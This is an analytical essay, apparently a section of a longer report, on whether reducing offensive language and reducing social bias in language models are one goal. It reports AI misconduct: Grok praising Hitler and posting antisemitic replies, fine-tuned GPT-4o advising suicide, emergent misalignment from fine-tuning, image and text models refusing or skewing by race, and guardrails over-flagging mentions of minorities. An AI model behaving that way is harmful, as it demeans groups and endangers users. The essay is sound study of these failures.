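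The author read the 75 answers that an automated grader rated worst and judged many of them harmless. The grader had marked answers down for swearing even though it was instructed to ignore tone. A follow-up, *megasilverfist's Shortform*, reports at least two distinct internal directions for emergent misalignment. If that holds up, removing profanity and removing hostility may require different changes inside a model.

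Social bias can also increase without any bad training examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in their original setting, then tested the models where the same behaviour was inappropriate. Failures on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The models had carried the behaviour over to the new setting, which explains the result without assuming that they had adopted a villainous persona. There would have been no reason to remove the training examples as offensive language.

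### Looser limits and the Grok episode

xAI's experience with Grok in July 2025 suggested that relaxing limits on offensive talk can lead a model to produce text hostile towards groups. Musk announced on July 4 that the company had improved Grok significantly. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally added outdated instructions to the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

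On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI apologised on July 12, said it had removed the outdated code, and promised to publish Grok's new system prompt. It also listed the instructions it held responsible. One was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another, described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, led Grok to match the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

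xAI had told Grok to be blunt and to fit in. For those who see one problem, it matters that these instructions led to hatred of Jews even though neither mentioned them. The posts were also public, so they resemble Waldron's posters much more than a private chat would.

But the chatbot received both instructions at once, so nobody can tell from this episode whether permission to offend mattered. A chatbot that copies the tone of extremist posts could produce antisemitic replies without such permission. xAI could test this by giving the same model each instruction separately and having it answer the same posts, but its statement reports no such test.

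Musk's and xAI's accounts are also hard to reconcile. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. On the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reproduces the post. If Musk was right, the hostility was already in the model and looser instructions exposed it, as the argument requires. If xAI's account is complete, much of the hostility may have come from the posts Grok was imitating.

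Controlled experiments that trained models to refuse less give mixed results. Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, which did what users asked but did not show the same broad misalignment as the models trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. About half of those answers recommended suicide to people with ordinary problems, and most of the rest were reckless instructions or lists of insults that nobody had asked for. Training the model to insult on request had therefore also led it to give insults in other conversations, but Wang and colleagues do not describe those insults as aimed at social groups.

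The two goals clearly overlap for hostile speech about groups, because that speech is by definition offensive and treats groups unequally, whatever mechanism produces it. The overlap remains unproven for polite stereotypes. The best evidence is the regard result from Yang and colleagues, but it covers only one attribute in one small model, and the research on personas mostly measured open hostility. A more direct test would be to weaken the toxic persona feature and then check whether the model still ranks job applications differently when only the applicant's name changes.

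## The case that they are distinct and that merging them does harm

Fairness researchers who object to merging the two goals can accept that a racist slur is both offensive and a form of unequal treatment. They worry more about cases where offence and unequal treatment come apart. Put together from several works, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Offence is a state of mind in someone who reads or hears something, whereas discrimination wrongs people whether or not they ever learn of it.
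2. A model can therefore offend people without discriminating, and discriminate without offending anyone.
3. The usual tools for removing offensive language react to particular words or to how rude a text sounds. They miss courteous discrimination and catch harmless text that happens to contain the same words.
4. Developers who merge the goals rely on those tools for both, or take a good result on offensive language as evidence about bias.
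5. Merging the goals therefore leaves social bias in place and sometimes adds to it.

The claims about offence and discrimination are philosophical, but those about tools and developers are empirical and could turn out to be false.

### Offence and discrimination

*Offense to Others*, the second volume of Joel Feinberg's *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988), is about when a state may ban conduct because it offends people. Feinberg treats offence as a disliked state of mind. In a passage from the first volume, reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), he lists disgust, irritation, embarrassment and even boredom. He thinks these states have little in common except that they don't hurt and everyone dislikes them.

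Feinberg would ban only some offensive conduct. As Simester and von Hirsch (2002) explain in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, he weighs how strong and widespread the offence is, and how easily people could avoid it, against the conduct's value to the person doing it and to society. Pornography in an adult cinema counts as less serious because people have to go there to see it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that swears at its user's request is hardly a problem.

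People can't avoid discrimination they don't know about. Free Speech Debate's *Prevent harm, allow offence?* makes the general point that people can suffer harm to their finances or social standing without being aware of it.

Suppose an employer asks a model to write two reference letters from the same facts. The model praises Anna for her warmth and Peter for his technical skill. Both letters are courteous, but a company hiring an engineer will probably prefer Peter. If the model does this across thousands of letters, it disadvantages women without using offensive language. Conversely, a model might call a user's error message "a bloody mess". Some users will dislike the swearing, but it doesn't treat any social group worse than another.

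Simester and von Hirsch think Feinberg's account leaves out a requirement that the state have a reason for a ban beyond people's dislike. In their example, a stranger's garish orange tie may irritate everyone who sees it, but the stranger has wronged nobody. If dislike were enough, a state could ban begging once enough people found it annoying. A similar objection applies to toxicity scores. Perspective API defines a comment as toxic if it would probably drive someone out of a discussion, but people leave for bad reasons as well as good ones.

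But Simester and von Hirsch also narrow the gap between offence and discrimination. They regard a deliberate insult as a wrong because human dignity gives people a claim not to be demeaned. This brings racist insults close to the attacks on people's standing that concern Waldron. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* separates insulting people, which requires that someone take offence, from slurring them, which doesn't. A racial slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally demeans Black Americans even if nobody there objects.

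The moral difference therefore falls partly within offensive language, between undirected profanity and slurs, rather than neatly between offensive language and social bias. This weakens the claim that the two goals are wholly distinct, but it is also a reason not to handle profanity and slurs in the same way.

Feinberg's account also fits a model's output much better than its training data. Deleting a page from a corpus doesn't spare any user an unpleasant experience, since users don't read the corpus. Developers can justify the deletion only by its effect on what the model later writes.

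### What makes a slur wrong

A blocklist deletes a text for containing a slur. Whether this makes sense depends on what is wrong with using slurs, and philosophers disagree about that.

Luvell Anderson and Ernest Lepore hold that slurs are simply prohibited words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think using a slur offends the people who care about the prohibition, even if the word has no special derogatory meaning. This theory best suits a blocklist, which is also a list of prohibited words.

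Christopher Hom thinks that the wrong lies in what the word says. In a 2008 paper, he proposed that a slur for members of a group G has a meaning of this form:

ought to be subject to p₁ + … + pₙ because of being d₁ + … + dₙ, all because of being G

Each p is a kind of harmful treatment taken from racist practice, such as exclusion from management jobs. Each d is a negative trait taken from racist ideology, such as deviousness. Society fixes this meaning, so a speaker's kind intentions can't change it. Hom concludes that a slur is not true of anyone, because nobody ought to suffer such treatment for belonging to a group.

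On Hom's theory, a slur expresses support for discrimination. That helps explain why some people see offensive language and social bias as one problem, but it also means that someone could express the same idea in polite words that appear on no list of offensive words.

The theories differ from a blocklist in how they treat slurs used for purposes other than insult. One such purpose is reclamation, in which members of a group take over a word that others used against them. "Queer" is the standard example, and it now appears in the names of university programmes. Anderson and Lepore could say that the word stops offending where people stop caring about the prohibition. Hom's *Inflammatory Content* (2025) describes reclamation as a protest. A speaker applies the slur to friends from the same group, and since the speaker is unlikely to be insulting their own group, listeners infer that the speaker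 is rejecting the ideology behind the slur.

Both explanations depend on who is speaking and who is listening, which a list of words doesn't record. Taking reclaimed words off the list wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they can still give offence, as Antony (2025) points out in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*.

The blocklist is easier to defend when slurs are quoted. Anderson and Lepore note that quotation marks don't always remove the offence, which is why many people say "the N-word" even when they are only discussing it. Hom explains the offence differently, arguing that listeners have to think briefly in the racist's categories to understand the word. They may also suspect the speaker of using quotation as cover, either to hurt someone or for the thrill of saying the word. Hom still accepts that a teacher explaining bigotry, or a judge ruling on a hate speech case, may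 have good reason to quote a slur. A blocklist would delete the judge's ruling as well as the abuse.

The third case is testimony, in which people describe abuse they have suffered. Hom quotes a 1963 interview in which James Baldwin uses the N-word to deny that he is one, says that he is a man, and adds that white Americans must ask why they invented the idea. On Hom's theory, Baldwin's denial is literally true and a racist's assertion is false. Anderson and Lepore can explain why the word in the transcript disturbs readers without concluding that Baldwin did anything wrong. A blocklist containing the word would delete both Baldwin's statement and the racist's.

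Lepore's newer view is even closer to how a word filter works. According to the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (2022), he now holds that the offence comes from associations triggered by a word's sound or spelling. Hom objects that "chin" and "sink" resemble a slur for Chinese people but carry no such associations, while racists have used "Monday" as a code for the N-word, which it doesn't resemble. Simple filters make both kinds of mistake. They miss "Monday", and those that match parts of words block the name of the English town of Scunthorpe.

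Neither theory has won general acceptance. Daniel Whiting objects to the prohibition theory by imagining a society so prejudiced that even the targets of a slur accept it. Nobody there would prohibit the word or take offence, but it could still demean people. Raters hired from such a society would presumably mark the slur as acceptable.

Hom's theory has trouble explaining why a sentence such as "If any [slur] apply for the job, don't hire them" is plainly derogatory, because if the slur is true of nobody, the instruction applies to nobody. Robin Jeshion adds that slurs often help create the racist practices from which Hom thinks they get their meaning. If Jeshion is right, removing slurs could prevent some discrimination, as those who see offensive language and bias as one problem would hope. But removing slurs wouldn't help with discrimination expressed in polite language, and Jeshion's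 point gives no reason to delete Baldwin's writing.

### Criticism from fairness research

Fairness researchers have made related criticisms of work on language models. Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers often used the word "bias" without explaining who is harmed and how. Of the 146 papers they read, 23 gave a vague reason for the work or none. About a third showed no apparent moral concern, and many of these aimed to improve system performance.

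Researchers also used "racial bias" for three different problems: models that associate African American names with unpleasant words, systems that rate a sentence's sentiment differently when the name in it changes, and toxicity classifiers that score tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first two involve the people a text mentions, while the third involves the people who wrote it. A developer could fix one of these problems without affecting the others.

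Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Otherwise, they fear, people will measure or reduce "only what is convenient". About 16% of the papers they surveyed named both an immediate harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant one, such as unfair screening of job applications. Many of these papers used the distant harm to justify the work but didn't measure that harm.

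The survey ends in May 2020 and covers research papers rather than companies' products, so it can't show how developers work now. Blodgett and colleagues don't oppose removing demeaning language, which they consider harmful in its own right. They object to vagueness, and that objection applies equally to a developer who promises a "safe" model without saying for whom.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) criticise word filters more directly in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of very large language models. Their main example is C4, whose creators discarded every page containing any word on a list of about 400. Most of the words relate to sex, but a few are racial slurs or terms connected with white supremacy.

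The list includes "twink", which gay men use for a slim, young-looking gay man. Bender and colleagues argue that deleting every page with such a word weakens the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people have built for themselves. The rule also removes text in which people reclaim slurs or describe their own groups positively. The list also includes "swastika", so the rule would delete a history of Nazi propaganda and a Hindu temple's page about the religious symbol.

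*Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that Shutterstock, an image company, compiled the list for a different purpose, to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Its test was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", a question whose answer the company calls subjective. That test is sensible for a search box, because a user who doesn't get "twink" as a suggestion can still type it. But a model can't learn from a page that developers have deleted.

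Bender and colleagues concede that the filter may remove pornography, with its stereotypes, and some hate speech. They didn't count the acceptable pages it deleted, so their claim about lost text was a prediction, which later researchers have tested. They would rather developers chose carefully what to put into a corpus than collected everything and tried to filter it afterwards. That would make it easier to represent neglected groups, though someone would still have to decide which texts to include.

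### Three alleged costs

Critics allege that merging the goals does three main harms: it gives false assurance, removes text by and about minorities, and directs too much effort at the more visible fault. All three claims are at least partly empirical, and developers have a reasonable reply to each.

A low toxicity score doesn't establish that a model is fair, but a developer, customer or regulator may assume it does. How often inoffensive models are biased is an empirical question. Startwords, a digital humanities journal, describes C4 as less explicitly racist and sexist than the web pages it came from but still racist and sexist in subtler ways. Yang and colleagues claim that detoxification can even make bias worse, though their results support this only weakly.

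Whether anyone is misled is a separate empirical question. To show that people are, researchers would need evidence, for instance, that teams with good toxicity results run fewer bias tests, or that customers trust those teams' models more in hiring.

Developers reply that they can add separate bias tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. This helps, but a test protects only against the bias it covers, and OpenAI's covers only gender. Tests that ask a model directly about groups can also miss covert bias, which appears only in indirect tasks. A developer who adds a separate test has also accepted the critics' main point, that success at one goal is poor evidence of success at the other.

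**Lost text** is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can count what a filter deletes and check how well a model handles language from different groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) warn that speakers of African American English may have to switch to another variety of English before a detoxified model understands them. They also mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Zo would not have insulted a Muslim user, but it would have refused to talk about the user's religion.

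Developers can reply that a coarse filter is better than none. Xu and colleagues agree that detoxification reduces toxicity, and Bender and colleagues accept that C4's list probably catches some of its intended targets. This reply is also an empirical claim that depends on the alternatives. On Meta's benchmark, post-training removed almost all of Llama 2's toxic output, even though the training data was only lightly filtered. A coarse filter is therefore easier to defend for a model that people will use without post-training.

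Even with full data on both sides, someone would have to decide how much lost text is worth a given reduction in abuse. That is a moral question, and it is harder because the people who lose the text may not be those the filter protects.

**Misplaced effort.** Critics suspect that developers put too much effort into offensive language and too little into bias, because anyone can post a screenshot of a slur, while finding a pattern in reference letters takes a study. NYU Tandon's *Banned* provides a small piece of evidence from GitHub Copilot, a code-suggestion tool that had a blocklist of 1,170 words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who examined the list, called it "really just a list of bad words". He said that no company wants to be the subject of the next viral thread, and he thought some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

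This is one outsider's reading of one list. It shows a plausible motive, but it doesn't show that GitHub neglected anything else. A list of 1,170 words also takes little effort to make, so it can't have displaced much other work.

Developers reply that users do want less abuse, and that visible faults matter to the people who see them. Abusive output can also make a model useless. Vanian (2020), in *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic*, reported the concern that models' tendency to produce "racist, sexist, or otherwise toxic language" hinders their safe deployment. The phrase treats racism and sexism as kinds of toxicity, which is the merger critics dislike, but such output can hinder deployment however it is classified.

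Users' wish for less abuse doesn't settle how developers should divide their effort, though. People can't complain about unequal treatment they never notice, so developers who rely on user demand will tend to underestimate it. To show that effort is misplaced, critics would need to compare what companies spend on each goal and show that work on offensive language takes resources away from work on bias. It might instead add resources, if companies also use their raters and tests for offensive language to look for bias.

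## The case that both goals impose contested values

Other critics object to both goals as developers pursue them, because choosing a model's words and framings means making value judgements for everyone who uses it. They disagree about whose values prevail. Conservative critics think developers build progressive politics into their models. Pluralist critics, many of them fairness researchers, think filters enforce the manners of a dominant group.

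### The charge of progressive politics

In the United States, the conservative charge became government policy on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology. According to the order, DEI in AI includes "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes building in concepts such as "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

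The order gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but agreed to make them for other races. In the third example, a model told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

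The refusal to celebrate white people is a plain case of social bias, since the model treated people differently by race. So the order objects to debiasing that changes who appears in a model's output, and to certain theories about where inequality comes from, but not to equal treatment as a goal. Those theories matter to the research too. Gallegos and colleagues, for instance, trace social bias to historical and structural differences in power, which is close to the idea of systemic racism. The order has much less to do with offensive language. Its only example is misgendering, and it doesn't mention slurs or profanity.

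Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

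DEI is the only dogma the order names. Supporters can reply that an order written in response to particular failures will naturally name those failures. But when a neutrality rule's only example comes from the left, the officials who enforce it have less reason to look for dogma from the right.

### From the order to contracts

The order applies only to what the government buys, and it advises against regulating models in the private market. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), turned the order into instructions for agencies in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for basic documents, such as the acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and test results. They may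 also ask which kinds of output the filters restrict and how the vendor tested for bias, for instance with pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

Agencies have put the neutrality principle into contracts in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, published a draft clause in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Department of Energy sent its contracting officers its own clause in May, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

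| Document | Names DEI as a dogma | Ideological judgements it allows | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Those the user prompts or can readily see | Vendors disclose system prompts, specifications or evaluations |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | No | Same as the order | Documents from the vendor, with more on request |
| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | Yes | No stated exception | Documents, plus government benchmarks that GSA need not disclose |
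| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No | A perspective the user explicitly requests | Vendor's tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias |

The Department of Energy's clause has the most even-handed wording. By default, a system may not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Although the clause grew out of an order against DEI, it also requires vendors to test for demographic bias, which is a form of social bias. But taken literally, the ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint conflicts with truth-seeking, because a model that says the Holocaust happened disadvantages the viewpoint of people who deny it.

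GSA has revised its clause twice. The second draft dates from 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). In August, technology companies still objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then issued the clause around the start of October as a "deviation", which allows it to use the text before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause takes effect on 19 October and includes some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

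The clause is therefore in use, though GSA could still change it during rulemaking. The neutrality requirement doesn't depend on GSA's wording, because agencies must include terms on both principles in any new contract for a language model while the OMB memo is in force.

### Lawful words and adult users

Another argument against steering adults away from lawful words is based on free speech, and it applies whether or not developers are progressive. Profanity, most insults and most uses of slurs are legal in the United States. An adult may want them for a novel or a satire, or may simply like blunt talk. A model that refuses, or quietly supplies something milder, replaces the user's taste with the developer's. A single prudish editor does little harm because a writer can find another, but a few companies whose models underlie thousands of products have much more influence over how people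 write.

Feinberg's account of offence supports part of this argument, since users who ask for crude language have chosen to see it. GSA's first draft nearly made a similar principle official, because it prohibited systems from refusing to produce output on the basis of their vendors' discretionary policies. The rule would have protected government customers rather than the public, and it covered far more than crude language.

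Developers can reply that declining to write something is different from banning it, since users can still write the words themselves or use another model. This reply works better for refusals than for pretraining filters. Users know when a model refuses, but nobody can easily tell which phrases it never suggests because a filter removed them from the training data.

The free-speech argument also covers only what users want to say or read. A novelist may need a foul-mouthed villain, but that is no reason for the model to swear at other people. Free speech also doesn't protect an employer's model that ranks applicants by race. So the argument is mainly an objection to detoxification, while the executive order is mainly an objection to debiasing, and someone could accept either without the other.

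### The manners of a dominant group

Pluralist critics worry more about people whose ordinary speech a filter treats as rude, such as speakers of African American English. If developers delete text based on toxicity scores, speakers of one variety of English in effect set the standard of politeness for speakers of all the others.

Some of these critics describe the problem as epistemic injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Fricker means a wrong done to people as holders and sharers of knowledge. One kind is testimonial injustice, in which listeners give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In Fricker's example, from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth.

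The other kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people's society lacks the concepts to make sense of their experience because people like them have had little say in shaping its shared ideas. Before American feminists coined the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, women who experienced it had trouble explaining to others, and sometimes to themselves, what was wrong.

Stranisci and colleagues apply the term to language models, though they don't cite Fricker. They describe an "epistemic erasure" in which pretraining filters delete a disproportionate share of the sentences that mention marginalised groups, and guardrail models then flag such mentions when the language model is in use. In their audit, most of the systems over-flagged mentions of transgender people and women, among others.

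Hermeneutical injustice fits these findings better than testimonial injustice does. If a blocklist deletes the pages where gay men use "twink" among themselves, a model has less chance to learn what the word means to them, and it may then explain gay life to its users in outsiders' terms. How much models lose this way is an empirical question. A classifier that flags a sentence for containing the word "transgender" does resemble a prejudiced listener, but testimonial injustice is a wrong to the speaker, and the audit recorded whom each sentence mentioned, not who wrote it.

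Stranisci and colleagues want developers to consult members of affected groups about how training data represents them. They also want developers to examine the harm categories and raters behind their guardrail models, instead of assuming a "view from nowhere". Finally, they recommend data sovereignty, the principle that communities should control data about themselves. That could amount to a veto, whereas consultation is a modest request because it leaves the decision to developers.

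Giving affected groups a say doesn't remove the value judgement, because members of a group disagree. The audit contains a small example, although its two annotators were students, not sex workers. They wanted to remove some sentences advertising sex work because they objectified sex workers, but keep other, similar sentences because deleting them would make sex workers less visible. Sex workers might well disagree for the same reasons, and a developer would still have to choose whom to follow.

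### The quarrel over GLAAD's advice

In June 2026 the two kinds of criticism came into conflict over *Build for Everyone* (2026), a document from GLAAD, an American organisation that campaigns on how media represent LGBTQ people. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) reported on a preview of the document at an Axios event. In its opening letter, GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes that "Neutrality is no longer an option".

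GLAAD wants developers to train models on data that reflects LGBTQ lives and to consult LGBTQ experts early. It also wants AI systems that moderate online posts to catch new slurs and coded insults without suppressing legitimate LGBTQ expression. The concern about suppression is similar to the pluralists' complaint about crude filters, but GLAAD is less pluralist about what models should say. It rejects "both-sidesism" that treats anti-LGBTQ claims as equal to established research.

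GLAAD's main case study concerns conversion therapy, the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 could present both sides of contentious issues. When GLAAD then asked about "unwanted same-sex attraction", the model listed conversion therapy among the approaches some people explore. GLAAD points out that all major American medical and mental health organisations have condemned the practice, and argues that following them is a matter of accuracy, not ideology.

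Jenni Olson, who runs GLAAD's social media safety programme, described this test in more detail in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*. The model's first answer warned that conversion therapy was harmful and suggested supportive organisations. The recommendation appeared only after the second and third prompts. The test therefore shows that the model could give such advice, but not how often it did.

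*Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI*, a scornful response from the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, accuses GLAAD of wanting to censor homophobic speech while protecting gay expression. It also questions some of GLAAD's evidence. GLAAD quotes the companion chatbot Replika calling for killing gay people, but the quotation comes from a study of anonymous Reddit posts that left out the user's prompts. GLAAD also quotes hostile statements about gay people from a 2024 UNESCO study, but the model that produced them, GPT-2, dates from 2019.

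These criticisms of the evidence are reasonable. GLAAD describes the UNESCO findings as coming from "2024-era models", which is wrong for GPT-2. GLAAD also says companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether such problems persist. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, but they can test current models with the same prompts. However, the Daily Caller News Foundation doesn't dispute the Llama 4 result, which is better evidence for GLAAD's concern about false balance.

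GLAAD and the executive order both appeal to truth, so they disagree partly about which questions have factual answers. Whether conversion therapy works and whether it causes harm are empirical questions. A model that followed the order's truth-seeking principle would have to report the research findings, even if one side of a political dispute disliked them.

Other disagreements are harder to settle with evidence. The order lists "transgenderism" among the concepts that developers should not build into models. Olson, discussing Meta's rules for its platforms, calls the word an anti-trans term invented to present being transgender as an ideology. Developers adopt Olson's view of the word if they put it on a blocklist, and the order's view if they let a model use it as an ordinary description. A model can quote the word when summarising the order, but it still needs its own terms for answering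 questions about transgender people.

### Two replies

Civil liberties groups worry that a government could use a neutrality requirement to impose its own politics. On 3 August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn asked GSA to remove the "unbiased AI principles" from its June draft. They praised other changes, including stronger privacy protections and the removal of a requirement that systems produce output for "all lawful purposes".

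The coalition thinks terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" are too vague for a developer to implement or measure (EPIC, 2026). The draft also let the government judge compliance with its own benchmarks, and a vendor that failed could lose the contract and have to pay decommissioning costs. The coalition fears that developers would adjust their models to suit whichever administration was in power.

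This objection is a prediction about incentives, not a report of actual abuse. GSA's first draft makes the prediction more believable, because under that draft a vendor could have failed a benchmark it had no right to see. Conservatives also have reason to take the objection seriously, because a later administration could decide that "objectivity" requires acknowledging systemic racism.

The government can reply that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that the order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing documents. This reply is persuasive as long as agencies ask only for disclosure. When an agency scores a model's answers, someone in government has to decide which answers are right.

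Developers can also reply to both kinds of critic that leaving a corpus alone means adopting its values, along with the injustices that Weidinger and colleagues warned about. GLAAD makes a similar point about data that presents LGBTQ lives as "fringe". Web text overrepresents people who write a lot online, and developers already make a choice when they collect it.

The reply shows that doing nothing isn't neutral, but it doesn't support any particular change. Critics can accept that every corpus has a slant and still object when a company adds another on purpose. The order makes the same distinction, because it forbids developers only from intentionally building in ideological judgements. A developer could therefore leave in a slant inherited from the web without breaking the rule, but break it by correcting the slant if officials thought the correction ideological. The Energy Department's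 clause largely avoids this problem because it applies to a model's default behaviour, whatever caused it.

### Conflicts and common ground

The two sides' demands conflict most directly over gender identity, since any wording a model uses about it will seem partisan to one of them. They also disagree about who should decide. The order gives the decision to an elected government acting as a customer, while pluralists want affected groups to play a large part.

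The conflict over representation may be smaller than it looks. The complaint in the order is about pictures that changed the race or sex of historical figures, while GLAAD's is about image models that tend to portray LGBTQ people as young and white with purple hair. A developer could keep historical figures accurate and vary the people in pictures when the user hasn't asked for anyone in particular. Officials who read the order's ban on "manipulation" strictly might still object to the variation.

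Both sides also have reason to dislike filters that judge text by its words alone. These filters block lawful speech that free-speech advocates want to protect and delete reclaimed words that pluralists want to keep. Guardrail models can also suppress political opinions. Stranisci and colleagues quote a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners for its voter drive. No pretraining filter in their audit flagged it, but all three guardrail models marked it unsafe. One annotator objected that removing it would mean the "loss of some political points of view". The researchers plan to extend their audit to religion and political belief, which would make it useful to conservatives too.

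Publishing the filtering rules would partly satisfy everyone. The OMB memo already lets agencies ask what a vendor's filters restrict, and Stranisci and colleagues want developers to release their blocklists along with figures on how often each list flags text about different groups. Classifiers have no word list, but developers could publish the instructions they gave to the people who labelled the training examples. Disclosure would make filters somewhat easier to evade, but it would also expose mistakes. Critics were able to object to "twink" and "swastika" on C4's blocklist because they could read the list.

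Published instructions for raters would also reveal disagreements that a single toxicity score hides. For example, they might specify whether to mark "transgenderism" as demeaning. Conservatives and LGBTQ advocates could then debate that rule directly, but a developer training one model for both groups would still have to choose.

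## Whether a toxicity score can stand in for a measure of bias

A toxicity classifier learns from people's ratings, so the instructions the raters received and the views they held affect every score it later gives. Developers build one in four steps:

1. They collect comments, for example from Wikipedia's discussion pages or from Twitter.
2. They pay several people to rate each comment and combine the ratings into one label, usually by averaging or majority vote.
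3. They train a model to predict the label from the text alone.
4. They or their users choose a threshold, such as 0.5, above which a text counts as toxic.

Researchers have mostly used Perspective API to test language models for toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They also found that the API's raters did not apply its published definition of toxicity, which counts a rude comment only if it is also likely to drive people out of a discussion. The rating instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone, so a rude joke that would drive nobody away could still be labeled toxic.

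The service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Old results were already hard to compare because Jigsaw had retrained the model without numbering its versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models changed.

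The closure won't end the influence of Perspective's raters. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can keep studying its errors.

They add that Perspective's scores assume an even mix of toxic and non-toxic text, which hardly any real corpus has. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of being toxic in such a mix, it would mean a chance of about 2.3% in a corpus where only 1% of texts are toxic. Most texts scoring 0.7 there would be false alarms, which could create bias if they came disproportionately from particular social groups.

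### How raters shape the score

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two large collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. In both, tweets with more African American English (AAE) vocabulary were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive", with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets the crowd workers had not objected to, one classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The other marked 26.0% of the AAE tweets and 4.5% of the white-aligned tweets as abusive. Both classifiers therefore over-flagged AAE even by the crowd workers' own standards.

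The correlations alone don't show that the raters misjudged AAE. One collection began with a search for terms from a hate-speech database, so its AAE tweets may really have been ruder than average. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of raters. The first group saw only the text, the second was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race.

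| What raters knew | AAE tweets rated offensive to someone | AAE tweets rated offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All these differences from the text-only group are statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have been anxious not to seem prejudiced, so the experiment can't establish which ratings were right. But a text-only classifier is trained on ratings from people who saw only the text, and those people judged AAE more harshly.

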